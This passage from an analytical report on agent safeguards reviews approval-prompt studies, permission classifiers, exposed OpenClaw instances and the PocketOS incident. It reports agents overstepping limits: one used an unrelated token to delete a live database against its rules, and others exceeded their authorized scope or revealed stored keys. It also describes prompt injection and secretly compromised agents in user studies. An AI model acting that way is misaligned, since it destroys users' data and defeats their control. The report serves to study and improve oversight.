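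Both arguments imply that people will save their effort for risky requests, and to some extent they do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But two findings by Wu and colleagues are the opposite of what we would expect if users simply matched their effort to the stakes. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve something without close review, at 70% compared with 43% of the rest. This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavier users may both hear about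 more incidents and approve more actions.

One reason may be that users cannot tell which requests deserve the effort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a series of short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes faulty code that failed a visible check, and sometimes faulty code that passed it. Although the instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed the fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks where faulty code passed. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

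Participants who found the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, about 11 minutes instead of 6. A recent failure also seemed to help. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the extra caution after a failure may fade quickly. Participants had as much time as they wanted to check finished code, which is easier than judging a command in the middle of a task. They still missed most of the hidden faults and felt sure of their work. A user like this would sincerely tell a court that they had checked, but that would not settle whether the check met the legal standard of care.

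There is little sign so far that awareness alone helps with agents, although training is the usual remedy for inattentive employees. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Among those who noticed a risk, over 90% said afterwards that they would be more cautious. That is only an intention, though, and while 75% of participants were confident at the start that they could spot problems with AI, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

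### Prompts that people read

People do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million security warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Firefox users continued past only a tenth of warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, and Chrome users past a quarter. The rates for warnings about a website's encryption certificate were higher, at a third for Firefox users and 70.2% for Chrome users. WeLiveSecurity used the Chrome figure in its headline, *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought that either Chrome's users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones.

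Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. The share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The users and the danger were much the same, so Google had a large influence on how many people acted safely. An agent developer has the same kind of influence through its approval prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that people can do better under good conditions. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on every action, each described in plain language with the amount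 or recipient included. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

This is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, but the conditions were much easier. Participants spent a little over two minutes on 18 prompts, more than a third of which they should have refused. People stay alert when they keep finding problems, but a Claude Code user may approve dozens of harmless commands before a bad one appears. Some of the misses were also matters of preference. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The group blocked about two thirds of the other actions they should have refused, but about a third let the agent read private messages, and the same number let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

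In a second group, a model first approved the actions it judged safe and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. This resembles using a classifier to send doubtful cases to a person. It did not make people more careful, as they blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the group that saw everything. But the prompts included no warning that a model had found anything suspicious, and a clear one might have worked better.

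A third group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked to do. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized. Still, a vendor that gives users detailed settings cannot assume they will use them to make firm decisions.

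Interrupting people helps them notice attacks somewhat. In Li and colleagues' study, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong when the only safeguard was a notice at the start, 20% when a reminder appeared beside each reply, and 25% when an alert stopped the work after the agent produced something suspicious. These percentages are approximate because the published group sizes are inconsistent. An alert that roughly triples the detection rate is worth having, although three quarters of the people who received it still missed the attack. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Under the opening notice, they noticed 6.8% of the attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else.

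Showing more information does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. The existing display listed every step the agent had taken, and participants found it long and tiresome. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were barely more accurate, and they felt more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A study of 12 people may be too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

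Current commercial prompts fall far short of these experimental designs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed how products ask for approval and found that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Proposed file edits tend to come with a before-and-after view that the user can check, but a command may not reveal what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show them. If the user approves a harmful script, it seems wrong to call that a failure of user review when the vendor's prompt left out the information the user needed.

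"Always allow" buttons have a similar defect, because a person who clicks one to get rid of a prompt usually gives the agent permanent use of the whole tool. The experimental system in *Options, Not Clicks* limited each permission to a defined boundary, such as a set of files. Users could still dismiss the prompts, but doing so gave the agent much less access. This seems more promising than trying to make people read everything, since it limits the agent's access even when they don't read the prompts.

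### What the automated check misses

The classifier's 89% also needs qualifying, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found that every change did more harm than good.

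Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that automated checks in coding agents often approved actions the agents were not allowed to take. They tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, whose checker is open source, on 128 maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key that set out what the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond this, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, and the study found no statistically significant evidence that they could tell permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

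Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test files for a range of work tickets, without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. The agent proposed deleting the colleague's files too, and the check approved. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to do much better in Claude Code, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage of the check, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

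Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files and which parts of the system the agent could touch. The checks' miss rates for actions that had gone too far fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with these sentences included, none proposed exceeding the limits in 384 runs.

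These failure rates come from deliberately vague requests, so they do not describe ordinary use. But they show a kind of mistake where human review could add much more than the 6 extra catches in Anthropic's experiment. The user in the example knows, or can find out, that the files belong to a colleague, while the classifier has no access to that information. Yang and colleagues did not test whether users would notice the mistake in practice, and a prompt that shows only file names would not help them much.

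The evidence therefore supports asking users to state limits once at the start, while their attention is still on the task, rather than to catch violations later. This is only a partial answer because the researchers took their one-sentence limits from the answer key, and real users have to think of their own. If the bookkeeper had told the agent to pay only account numbers already in the firm's records, the classifier could have checked the payment against that instruction, provided it could see the records. But a bookkeeper who thought to give that instruction would already have half suspected the fraud.

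### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for customers who had already chosen another default. It also stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra computing the classifier uses. Business customers on other plans had to opt in at first. From version 2.1.283, auto mode became the default in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which brings in many people who have never used a command line.

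The new default also overrides some of users' careless settings. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, so those commands go to the classifier too. The developer now makes a decision that half of its command-line users had given up making. This is clearly an improvement for a user who had switched off all checks. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later experiment suggests that few such people exist, at least among paid testers, but it reports only an average and cannot rule them out.

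Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is reasonable because the classifier misses things and a mistake in these systems can be very expensive. It also fits the compliance budget, because a person who reviews only a few important actions can give each one more attention.

Auto mode does not stop and ask before every such change, so a user has to recognise beforehand that a task might affect a live system and switch to manual approval for it. Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes include an agent mistaking a shared system for a test system, and a user can easily make the same mistake. A user who does switch goes back to reading the kind of prompts that testers approved 86% of the time.

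Users also oversee agents in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards. Reviewing the results comes too late to stop a payment or keep a file from leaking. With fewer prompts to answer, the user's best remaining chance to prevent such a loss is to decide what the agent can reach before it starts.

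## How well users secure the machines and accounts an agent can reach

A user who wants to limit what an agent can reach should run it on a separate machine or in a container and give it its own accounts, so that it isn't signed in as its owner. The user should also issue passwords and access keys that permit only what the task requires, restrict the network so that strangers can't connect to the agent, install updates, and keep backups.

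These jobs limit different losses. If the bookkeeper's firm had run its agent on a separate laptop, an error could not have wiped the files on the bookkeeper's own machine. The agent would still have paid the fraudster, because the payment tool works from any machine. Backups can restore deleted files, but they can't recover lost money or undo the leak of an inbox. An agent that can reach the backup can also delete it along with the original.

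Someone with no technical training can reasonably be expected to give an agent its own email address, leave their bank account unconnected, accept software updates when prompted, and copy important files to a disk and then unplug it. They can't reasonably be expected to set up containers, private networks and limited access keys. For a team that shares one agent, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a dedicated machine or container, a separate operating system user and a separate browser profile, with no sign-in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account. A company's IT department can arrange all this in an afternoon, but a private user would first have to learn what most of it means.

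OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, seems to agree. Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, quotes him in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* as writing that "most non-techies should not install this". But Cruz also found that getting a basic version running took only two steps, installing the software and completing a short setup. Securing the agent takes far more skill, so non-technical people can easily install an agent they may not be able to secure, with only a warning to discourage them.

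### What the exposure counts measure

The best field data cover only one of these jobs, restricting network access. An OpenClaw user runs the agent from a control panel, a web page that should normally open only on the user's own machine. Scanning companies contact every public internet address and look for signs of that page.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* and Cruz's article report the original scans. The news report *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a later SecurityScorecard figure. Claw Times and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describe searches of Censys's database that two outsiders ran in March. Censys's most recent counts are in Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's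 *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Reported by | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Title of the control panel page |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, added together |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | The page's icon |
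| Later in February | Over 135,000 | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | SecurityScorecard's running count |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Claw Times | A live search of Censys's data, terms not given |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Censys's data, limited to hosts seen in the last two days |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Pogorelec | Censys's count of control panels |
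| July | Over 54,000 | Sabin | Censys's count of control panels |

Some of the differences reflect real growth, since Censys had found only about 1,000 instances a week before its January count. Others come from the search methods. Censys searched for page titles containing the project's two earlier names, so it missed any panel that already used the name OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard also searched by title at first and found 24,034 instances, then switched to icons and reported that the number had "climbed" to 40,214 within a day. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 showed an active control panel, slightly fewer than the first search found, so most of that day's increase probably came from the new method.

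The number of instances can also differ from the number of machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* notes that the 40,214 instances were on 28,663 internet addresses. Running totals also include experimental servers that people have since shut down. Cruz's figure includes every instance seen over 13 days, so it is higher than the number online at any one time. SecurityScorecard refreshed the count on its dashboard every 15 minutes, but does not explain in its report when it removes instances that have gone offline.

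The 500,000 figure is the least reliable. An executive at the security company Cato Networks looked it up during a conference interview, and *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies agents by their design, later repeated it. CyberDesserts searched the same database within days and found about an eighth as many. But CyberDesserts mistakenly compared its count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had halved since February. Censys's own count was higher a week later, so the fall probably came between April and July.

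Some "exposed" agents may also be decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cruz quotes the operators of one decoy on OpenClaw's default port, who saw the first probes within minutes. SecurityScorecard states that the instances it counted are not decoys but does not show how it checked. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) criticises an earlier count of exposed medical image servers for the same omission.

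An exposed instance shows that a stranger can load the panel's login page, and sometimes which version the owner runs, but not that the stranger can get in. Scanners don't log in, try attacks or see a machine's internal settings, as *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026) notes of its own data. Most of the panels Censys found in January required an access token, a kind of password. SecurityScorecard's description of the panels it found as exposed "with full system access" therefore goes beyond what a scan can establish. SecurityScorecard also linked tens of thousands of instances to earlier data breaches because the organisations hosting the machines appeared in breach records. If the host is a large cloud company, that link reveals almost nothing about the person renting the server.

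However, an agent that no scan can find may still be vulnerable. A flaw that OpenClaw fixed in late January could let an attacker take control through a malicious link even if the agent accepted only local connections, and closing the panel to the internet does not protect against prompt injection.

The counts support only the conclusion that tens of thousands of owners left a control panel reachable, even though OpenClaw's documentation recommended a safer way to connect from outside. They don't show what share of owners did so, because nobody knows how many installed the software. The closest figure to a rate comes from Modat, another scanning company, which found 1,487 machines announcing on the network that they ran the agent. On 28 January, outsiders could open the control panel on only 88 of them, or 6%. The sample was small, unusual and from the first days of the craze, but it suggests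 that most owners may have kept their panels closed.

### Defaults and instructions

It is hard to blame the owner for an open panel if OpenClaw shipped it that way. SecurityScorecard reported that the software accepted connections from anywhere by default, while Censys reported that it listened only locally. Both could be right. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary installation listens locally, but the ready-made container images accept outside connections, an exception the maintainers call deliberate. A user who follows the usual advice to isolate the agent in a container may therefore start with a weaker network setting than one who uses the ordinary installation.

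Many owners opened the panel to remote access themselves. According to Cruz, the setup process displayed stark warnings and offered a local-only option, but people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. Those who chose remote access then met an error message that recommended a safer connection but also named a setting that would relax the identity check. Cruz found that changing this setting was one of the two most common workarounds. OpenClaw's maintainers later narrowed the setting so that it no longer weakens identity checks on remote connections, which also protects owners who ignore warnings.

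A developer can require authentication rather than just recommend it, but users with weak tokens remain easy to attack. Until the end of January, owners could run the agent without a password or token, and Tenable reports that researchers found many control panels open to the internet without either. The first release under the name OpenClaw made authentication mandatory, but Cruz found that the software still accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

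The change also did not help people on older versions. Cruz found in scans that installations under the previous name kept increasing after the new release, for reasons Bitsight could not identify. In SecurityScorecard's sample, 78% of active panels still had one of the old names. This shows how slowly a safer default spreads when each owner has to install it, though it isn't strong evidence of neglect, because the scan was less than two weeks after the change. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change a setting for every customer at once. It can also let customers choose, as the data company Snowflake did with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

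Multi-factor authentication would help less with agents than with people because it protects logins, and an agent usually works with a stored key that a service accepts without a further check. Security then depends on how much the key permits and where the user keeps it.

### How quickly owners install updates

Keeping OpenClaw up to date would have been demanding even for a professional. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. One release can fix many flaws, so owners needed fewer than six updates a day. But Claw Times reports that administrators had to update each installation by hand, with no central way to update a group.

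n8n, a program that businesses use to connect AI agents to other services, gives some idea of how owners cope. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of the 113,926 exposed n8n servers. Of these, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind, although that represented only about four months. At nearly one release a day, an owner who updated once a month would always look badly out of date.

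Censys also tracked ordinary business software for more than two years. Before a critical flaw in Cleo, a file-transfer product, became public in October 2024, owners upgraded a median of 1.9% of their exposed servers each month, a rate at which only about a fifth would have been upgraded after a year. The monthly rate rose to 38.4% when the flaw became public, and after reports that criminals were exploiting it, 63% had moved to a newer version by January.

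These owners could evidently have updated sooner, but an emergency does not always prompt faster updates. Owners of Jenkins, a tool for building software, upgraded 5% to 9% of their servers a month and barely changed pace when flaws became public. For all four products that Censys tracked, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. Censys thinks the owners of those servers have probably abandoned them. Instructions can't reach an owner who has forgotten that the machine exists, so only automatic updates, or software that stops working after a certain age, would deal with those servers.

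### Credentials left in files

An agent needs credentials for every service it uses, and OpenClaw keeps many of them on the owner's disk. Tenable found that OpenClaw stored access keys, user profiles and the agent's memories in plain text. OpenClaw's maintainers document where the credentials are stored and tell owners to restrict who can read those files. The disk also holds transcripts of the agent's sessions, which any program with access to the files can read. Owners can store some tokens elsewhere, but they have to set this up themselves.

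In a test on Bitsight's own installation, Cruz asked the agent for its configuration. The first answer left out the secret key for the AI model. When Cruz asked again, the agent searched the machine and displayed the key. An agent can also come across a credential while doing an ordinary task and use it, as one did at the software company PocketOS.

SecurityScorecard found that some owners accidentally published files containing keys on public code-sharing sites, where a key remains in the project's history even after the owner deletes the file. Attackers routinely look for this kind of mistake. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes automated scanners that request files where badly configured web servers often leak secrets. Careful users can still lose credentials through software they had reason to trust. In January, attackers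 published add-ons for n8n that looked like legitimate integrations, and Censys found that at least eight of them collected credentials.

### Organisations and private users

Organisations can employ specialists, so it would be natural to hold them to a higher standard than individuals. But scans don't allow a direct comparison of the two, because a company's agent and a hobbyist's can look identical from outside. Cruz found OpenClaw in healthcare, finance and government, but most often in the technology sector, which includes the hosting companies where anyone can rent a $5 server.

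Evidence on organisations alone suggests that many secure their systems poorly. n8n, Cleo and Jenkins are largely business products, and the organisations running them were slow to update them. Rapid7 (2026) reports that most successful intrusions still begin with known, preventable weaknesses, such as exposed services, poor identity controls and unpatched equipment at the edge of a network. Censys's chief executive told Sabin that companies were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began building their own AI applications.

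Unlike private users, organisations can block an agent's port across the whole network, issue restricted accounts and forbid the software. In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. But an employee can still run an agent on a personal cloud account and give it a work password, and CyberDesserts points out that a scan of the employer's registered addresses would miss that agent. An organisation can therefore more reasonably be expected to secure a host than a private user can, but only for agents it knows about.

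### Protections that only the user can set

As the vendors argue, only users know their own systems and stakes, so a developer can't choose every protection in advance. Users may also have legitimate reasons to reach an agent from another machine. Container images probably accept outside connections because the agent would otherwise be hard to use from outside the container.

Forcing the safest configuration on everyone would disable much of what people installed the agent to do. The strictest settings that OpenClaw's maintainers publish keep the agent local and block shell commands, file tools and automation, which leaves something close to a messaging assistant. The maintainers offer these settings as a starting point, and owners can then re-enable tools one at a time. The maintainers' audit command can also fix some problems automatically, such as loose file permissions and chat groups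 open to anyone, but the owner still makes most decisions about what the agent can do.

A safe default that users can change preserves these uses. It also makes it easier to tell after a loss whether the user created the risk, as long as the software explained the consequences of the change and did not offer it merely as a way to clear an error. This works for settings the agent developer controls, such as the network default. Narrow credentials also depend on the company that issues them. The bookkeeper could have given the agent a login limited to paying known suppliers if the payment company offered one.

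## What tool providers control

A payment company can issue a login that can pay only known suppliers because its server controls what each login may do. The bookkeeper can't add that limit from outside that server, and the agent developer can enforce it only on requests that pass through the developer's software.

Tool providers also control several other safeguards. They can require a separate confirmation before an irreversible action, hold a deletion for a few days so the customer can reverse it, and keep backups where a deletion command can't reach them. They can also limit how many requests a customer's software sends and log the credential used for each one. These safeguards apply to every request that reaches the server, including those from an agent that has bypassed its developer's checks.

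Providers differ in how narrow a credential they offer. *Securing non-human identities*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes permissions that customers can restrict to particular resources, and tokens that scanners can recognise if someone leaks them. Ren (2026), in *Introducing fine-grained access tokens for ngrok*, announced similarly narrow tokens for the networking company ngrok, including its MCP server. By contrast, anyone who holds the password to a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it. Customers can store the password carefully, but as Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident*, they cannot make it read-only or restrict it to certain tables.

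### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the live database.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on Saturday 25 April that the incident had happened the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1469*, also gives 24 April. Some reports, including one in the database, give the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

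According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, and its backups disappeared too. Crane said this took nine seconds.

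PocketOS's own most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway was able to recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson attributes much of the delay to a support engineer who thought someone was already working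 on the case. Most of the harm therefore came from PocketOS being unable to use its data for two days, even though the data still existed.

### Who could have stopped it

Several parties could have prevented or reduced the loss. The costs below are estimates based on what each measure involves.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | Measure | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | Anthropic | Train the model to ask first | High, and never fully effective |
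| The agent found the token | PocketOS | Keep the token out of project files | Minutes |
| The agent sent the request | Cursor, or PocketOS through its settings | Approval prompt or automated action check | Interruptions, and some wrongly blocked actions |
| The token permitted deletion | Railway | Offer tokens limited to one kind of action | Substantial engineering work |
| The deletion took effect at once | Railway | Hold deleted volumes for 48 hours | Low, because the feature already existed elsewhere |
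| The backups disappeared too | Railway | Protect backups from a volume's deletion | Some engineering and storage |
| PocketOS had no recent copy | PocketOS | Export the database daily to another company | Some setup and a small storage bill |
| Recovery took two days | Railway | Pass urgent cases to someone who can restore data | Staff time |

The agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the software-failure site The Daily WTF, objects that a model can't explain its own reasoning and could list the rules simply because they were in the text it was responding to. This is right, and the "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Crane's more useful point is that a model may not follow written instructions,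 so something outside the model has to enforce them.

Cursor was the next party that could have stopped the deletion. In May 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that sensitive actions required the user's manual approval by default. Either someone approved the command, PocketOS had loosened the default, or the safeguard failed, and Crane's account does not establish which. The Daily WTF suspects that PocketOS had turned protections off. Crane points to a December 2025 bug, which a Cursor employee had acknowledged, that let agents act in a mode meant only for planning. Even an attentive user might have struggled to tell what the request would delete, because it contained the word "volumeDelete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

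Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the customer's systems. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. Both are partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment of a project, such as staging. A customer can therefore limit where a token works but not which actions it permits. A token for staging alone would probably have saved the database. But if the web addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, any token that could change them could also delete the live volume. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

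### Delays, confirmations and backups

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days and announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). It could almost certainly have done this earlier, since it only had to extend an existing feature and store each deleted volume for two more days. On the available evidence, Railway was the least-cost avoider at this step.

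Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, doubted this would work. An agent can type a name, and if a deletion takes two requests, it will look up the second one and send it. A text message to someone's phone would be harder to bypass, but an emailed code would not protect the bookkeeper's firm, whose agent reads its inbox. Requiring human approval would also break the scripts that companies use to delete things automatically.

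One commenter built a more practical version. The server's first reply lists what a request would delete and supplies a one-time code that the program must send back to proceed. This could correct an agent that had mistaken a live volume for a test volume, though it would not stop one that persisted. Amazon's cloud offers a deletion protection setting, which a program must switch off in a separate request before deleting anything.

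Railway's assistant prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. In May, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that the assistant had erased a live database. Railway's automated reply pointed out that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", which meant it had never run.

Unlike all these confirmations, a delay can help even if nobody spots the mistake beforehand. Someone still has to notice it before the delay ends. A company usually notices quickly when its main database is gone, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a quietly deleted archive might go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours.

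In February, Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a customer had raised the problem on the company's forum before the incident (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*). Crane concluded that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, so a copy survived, but customers can't restore or plan around backups they can't see.

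Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, but there still seems to be a gap for customers who wipe a volume, which empties it without deleting it. A forum reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) said that deleted volumes had a 48-hour grace period and indicated that wiped ones did not. In August, Railway still warned that wiping a volume removes its backups, and advised customers to export their data separately. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a safer arrangement for one of its storage services, which keeps backups independently of the volume so that customers can restore them after deleting the volume.

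Customers still need copies elsewhere, because they can't be sure what a provider will recover or how quickly. Chandler describes a case from March in which a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Amazon restored it within 24 hours, after the founder, Alexey Grigorev, had paid for faster support. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, but the precautions he then took all involved backups and deletion protection, not changes to the agent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that another developer lost data in July when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of it.

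### Rate limits and logs

Rate limits would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 API requests an hour, and it set its limits to protect the API from spam and misuse. Such limits help more when harm builds up over many requests, such as when an agent emails every customer on a list. For a deletion or a payment, how much a single request can do matters more.

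Logs can shorten an attack and help establish who caused a loss, but they can't prevent the first harmful request. An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows both uses. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes how an attacker stole a credential that Railway's servers used when building customers' software. Railway meant the credential only for that work, but another internal system also accepted it as trusted. About six and a half hours after the first break-in, an alert about unusual requests reached an engineer, who traced them to the stolen credential. The attacker still went on to decrypt stored secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

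Railway had made much the same mistake with its own credential as PocketOS had with the token, since each could do far more than its job required. The attack also weakens the argument that customers are safe if they store their keys properly, because the stolen secrets included some that customers had kept in Railway's own system for storing them. During the recovery, Railway invalidated every user session and token, which no customer could have done for the others.

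In November, Railway let workspace administrators see and revoke all their workspace's tokens, and added token creation and revocation to its audit logs. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) explains that previously only a token's creator could see or revoke it. The change should help companies find forgotten tokens. However, the administrators' list covers workspace tokens, and the token in PocketOS's files was an account token.

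### The blame and the later changes

Critics put much of the blame on PocketOS. The Daily WTF faulted it for leaving a key in its code, failing to understand its backups, and relying on one company for both hosting and backup. Many Hacker News commenters held Crane solely responsible, partly because he admitted no mistakes. Others thought he had reasonably relied on Cursor's marketing. Crane had quoted Cursor's claim that its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy live systems, and he told Leib afterwards, "I thought we were protected."

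PocketOS could easily have avoided its two most serious mistakes, the exposed token and the old backup. But it could not have obtained a token that only managed web addresses, or switched on a delay that the API did not have. The number of people each fix protects also matters. Railway's change to the API protected every customer at once, including those who would never have read the documentation, while moving PocketOS's key would protect only PocketOS.

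Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about its part in the deletion by the time Railway recovered the data. Cursor later changed its default. According to Cursor's *LLM safety and controls*, from version 3.6 an automatic review runs pre-approved commands, isolates others in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor warns that the list of pre-approved commands is "best-effort, not a security boundary". No evidence links this change to the PocketOS incident, and other agent developers were making similar changes. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* tells customers to combine such checks with firmer controls, but most of the tools for enforcing them across a company are available only on the Enterprise plan.

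Railway has been slower to narrow its tokens than to add the delay. In August, a customer asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete live data (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). Another user replied that Railway had none and suggested instructing the agent to ask permission before destructive actions, the same kind of instruction that PocketOS's agent had broken.

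### A tool that works as designed

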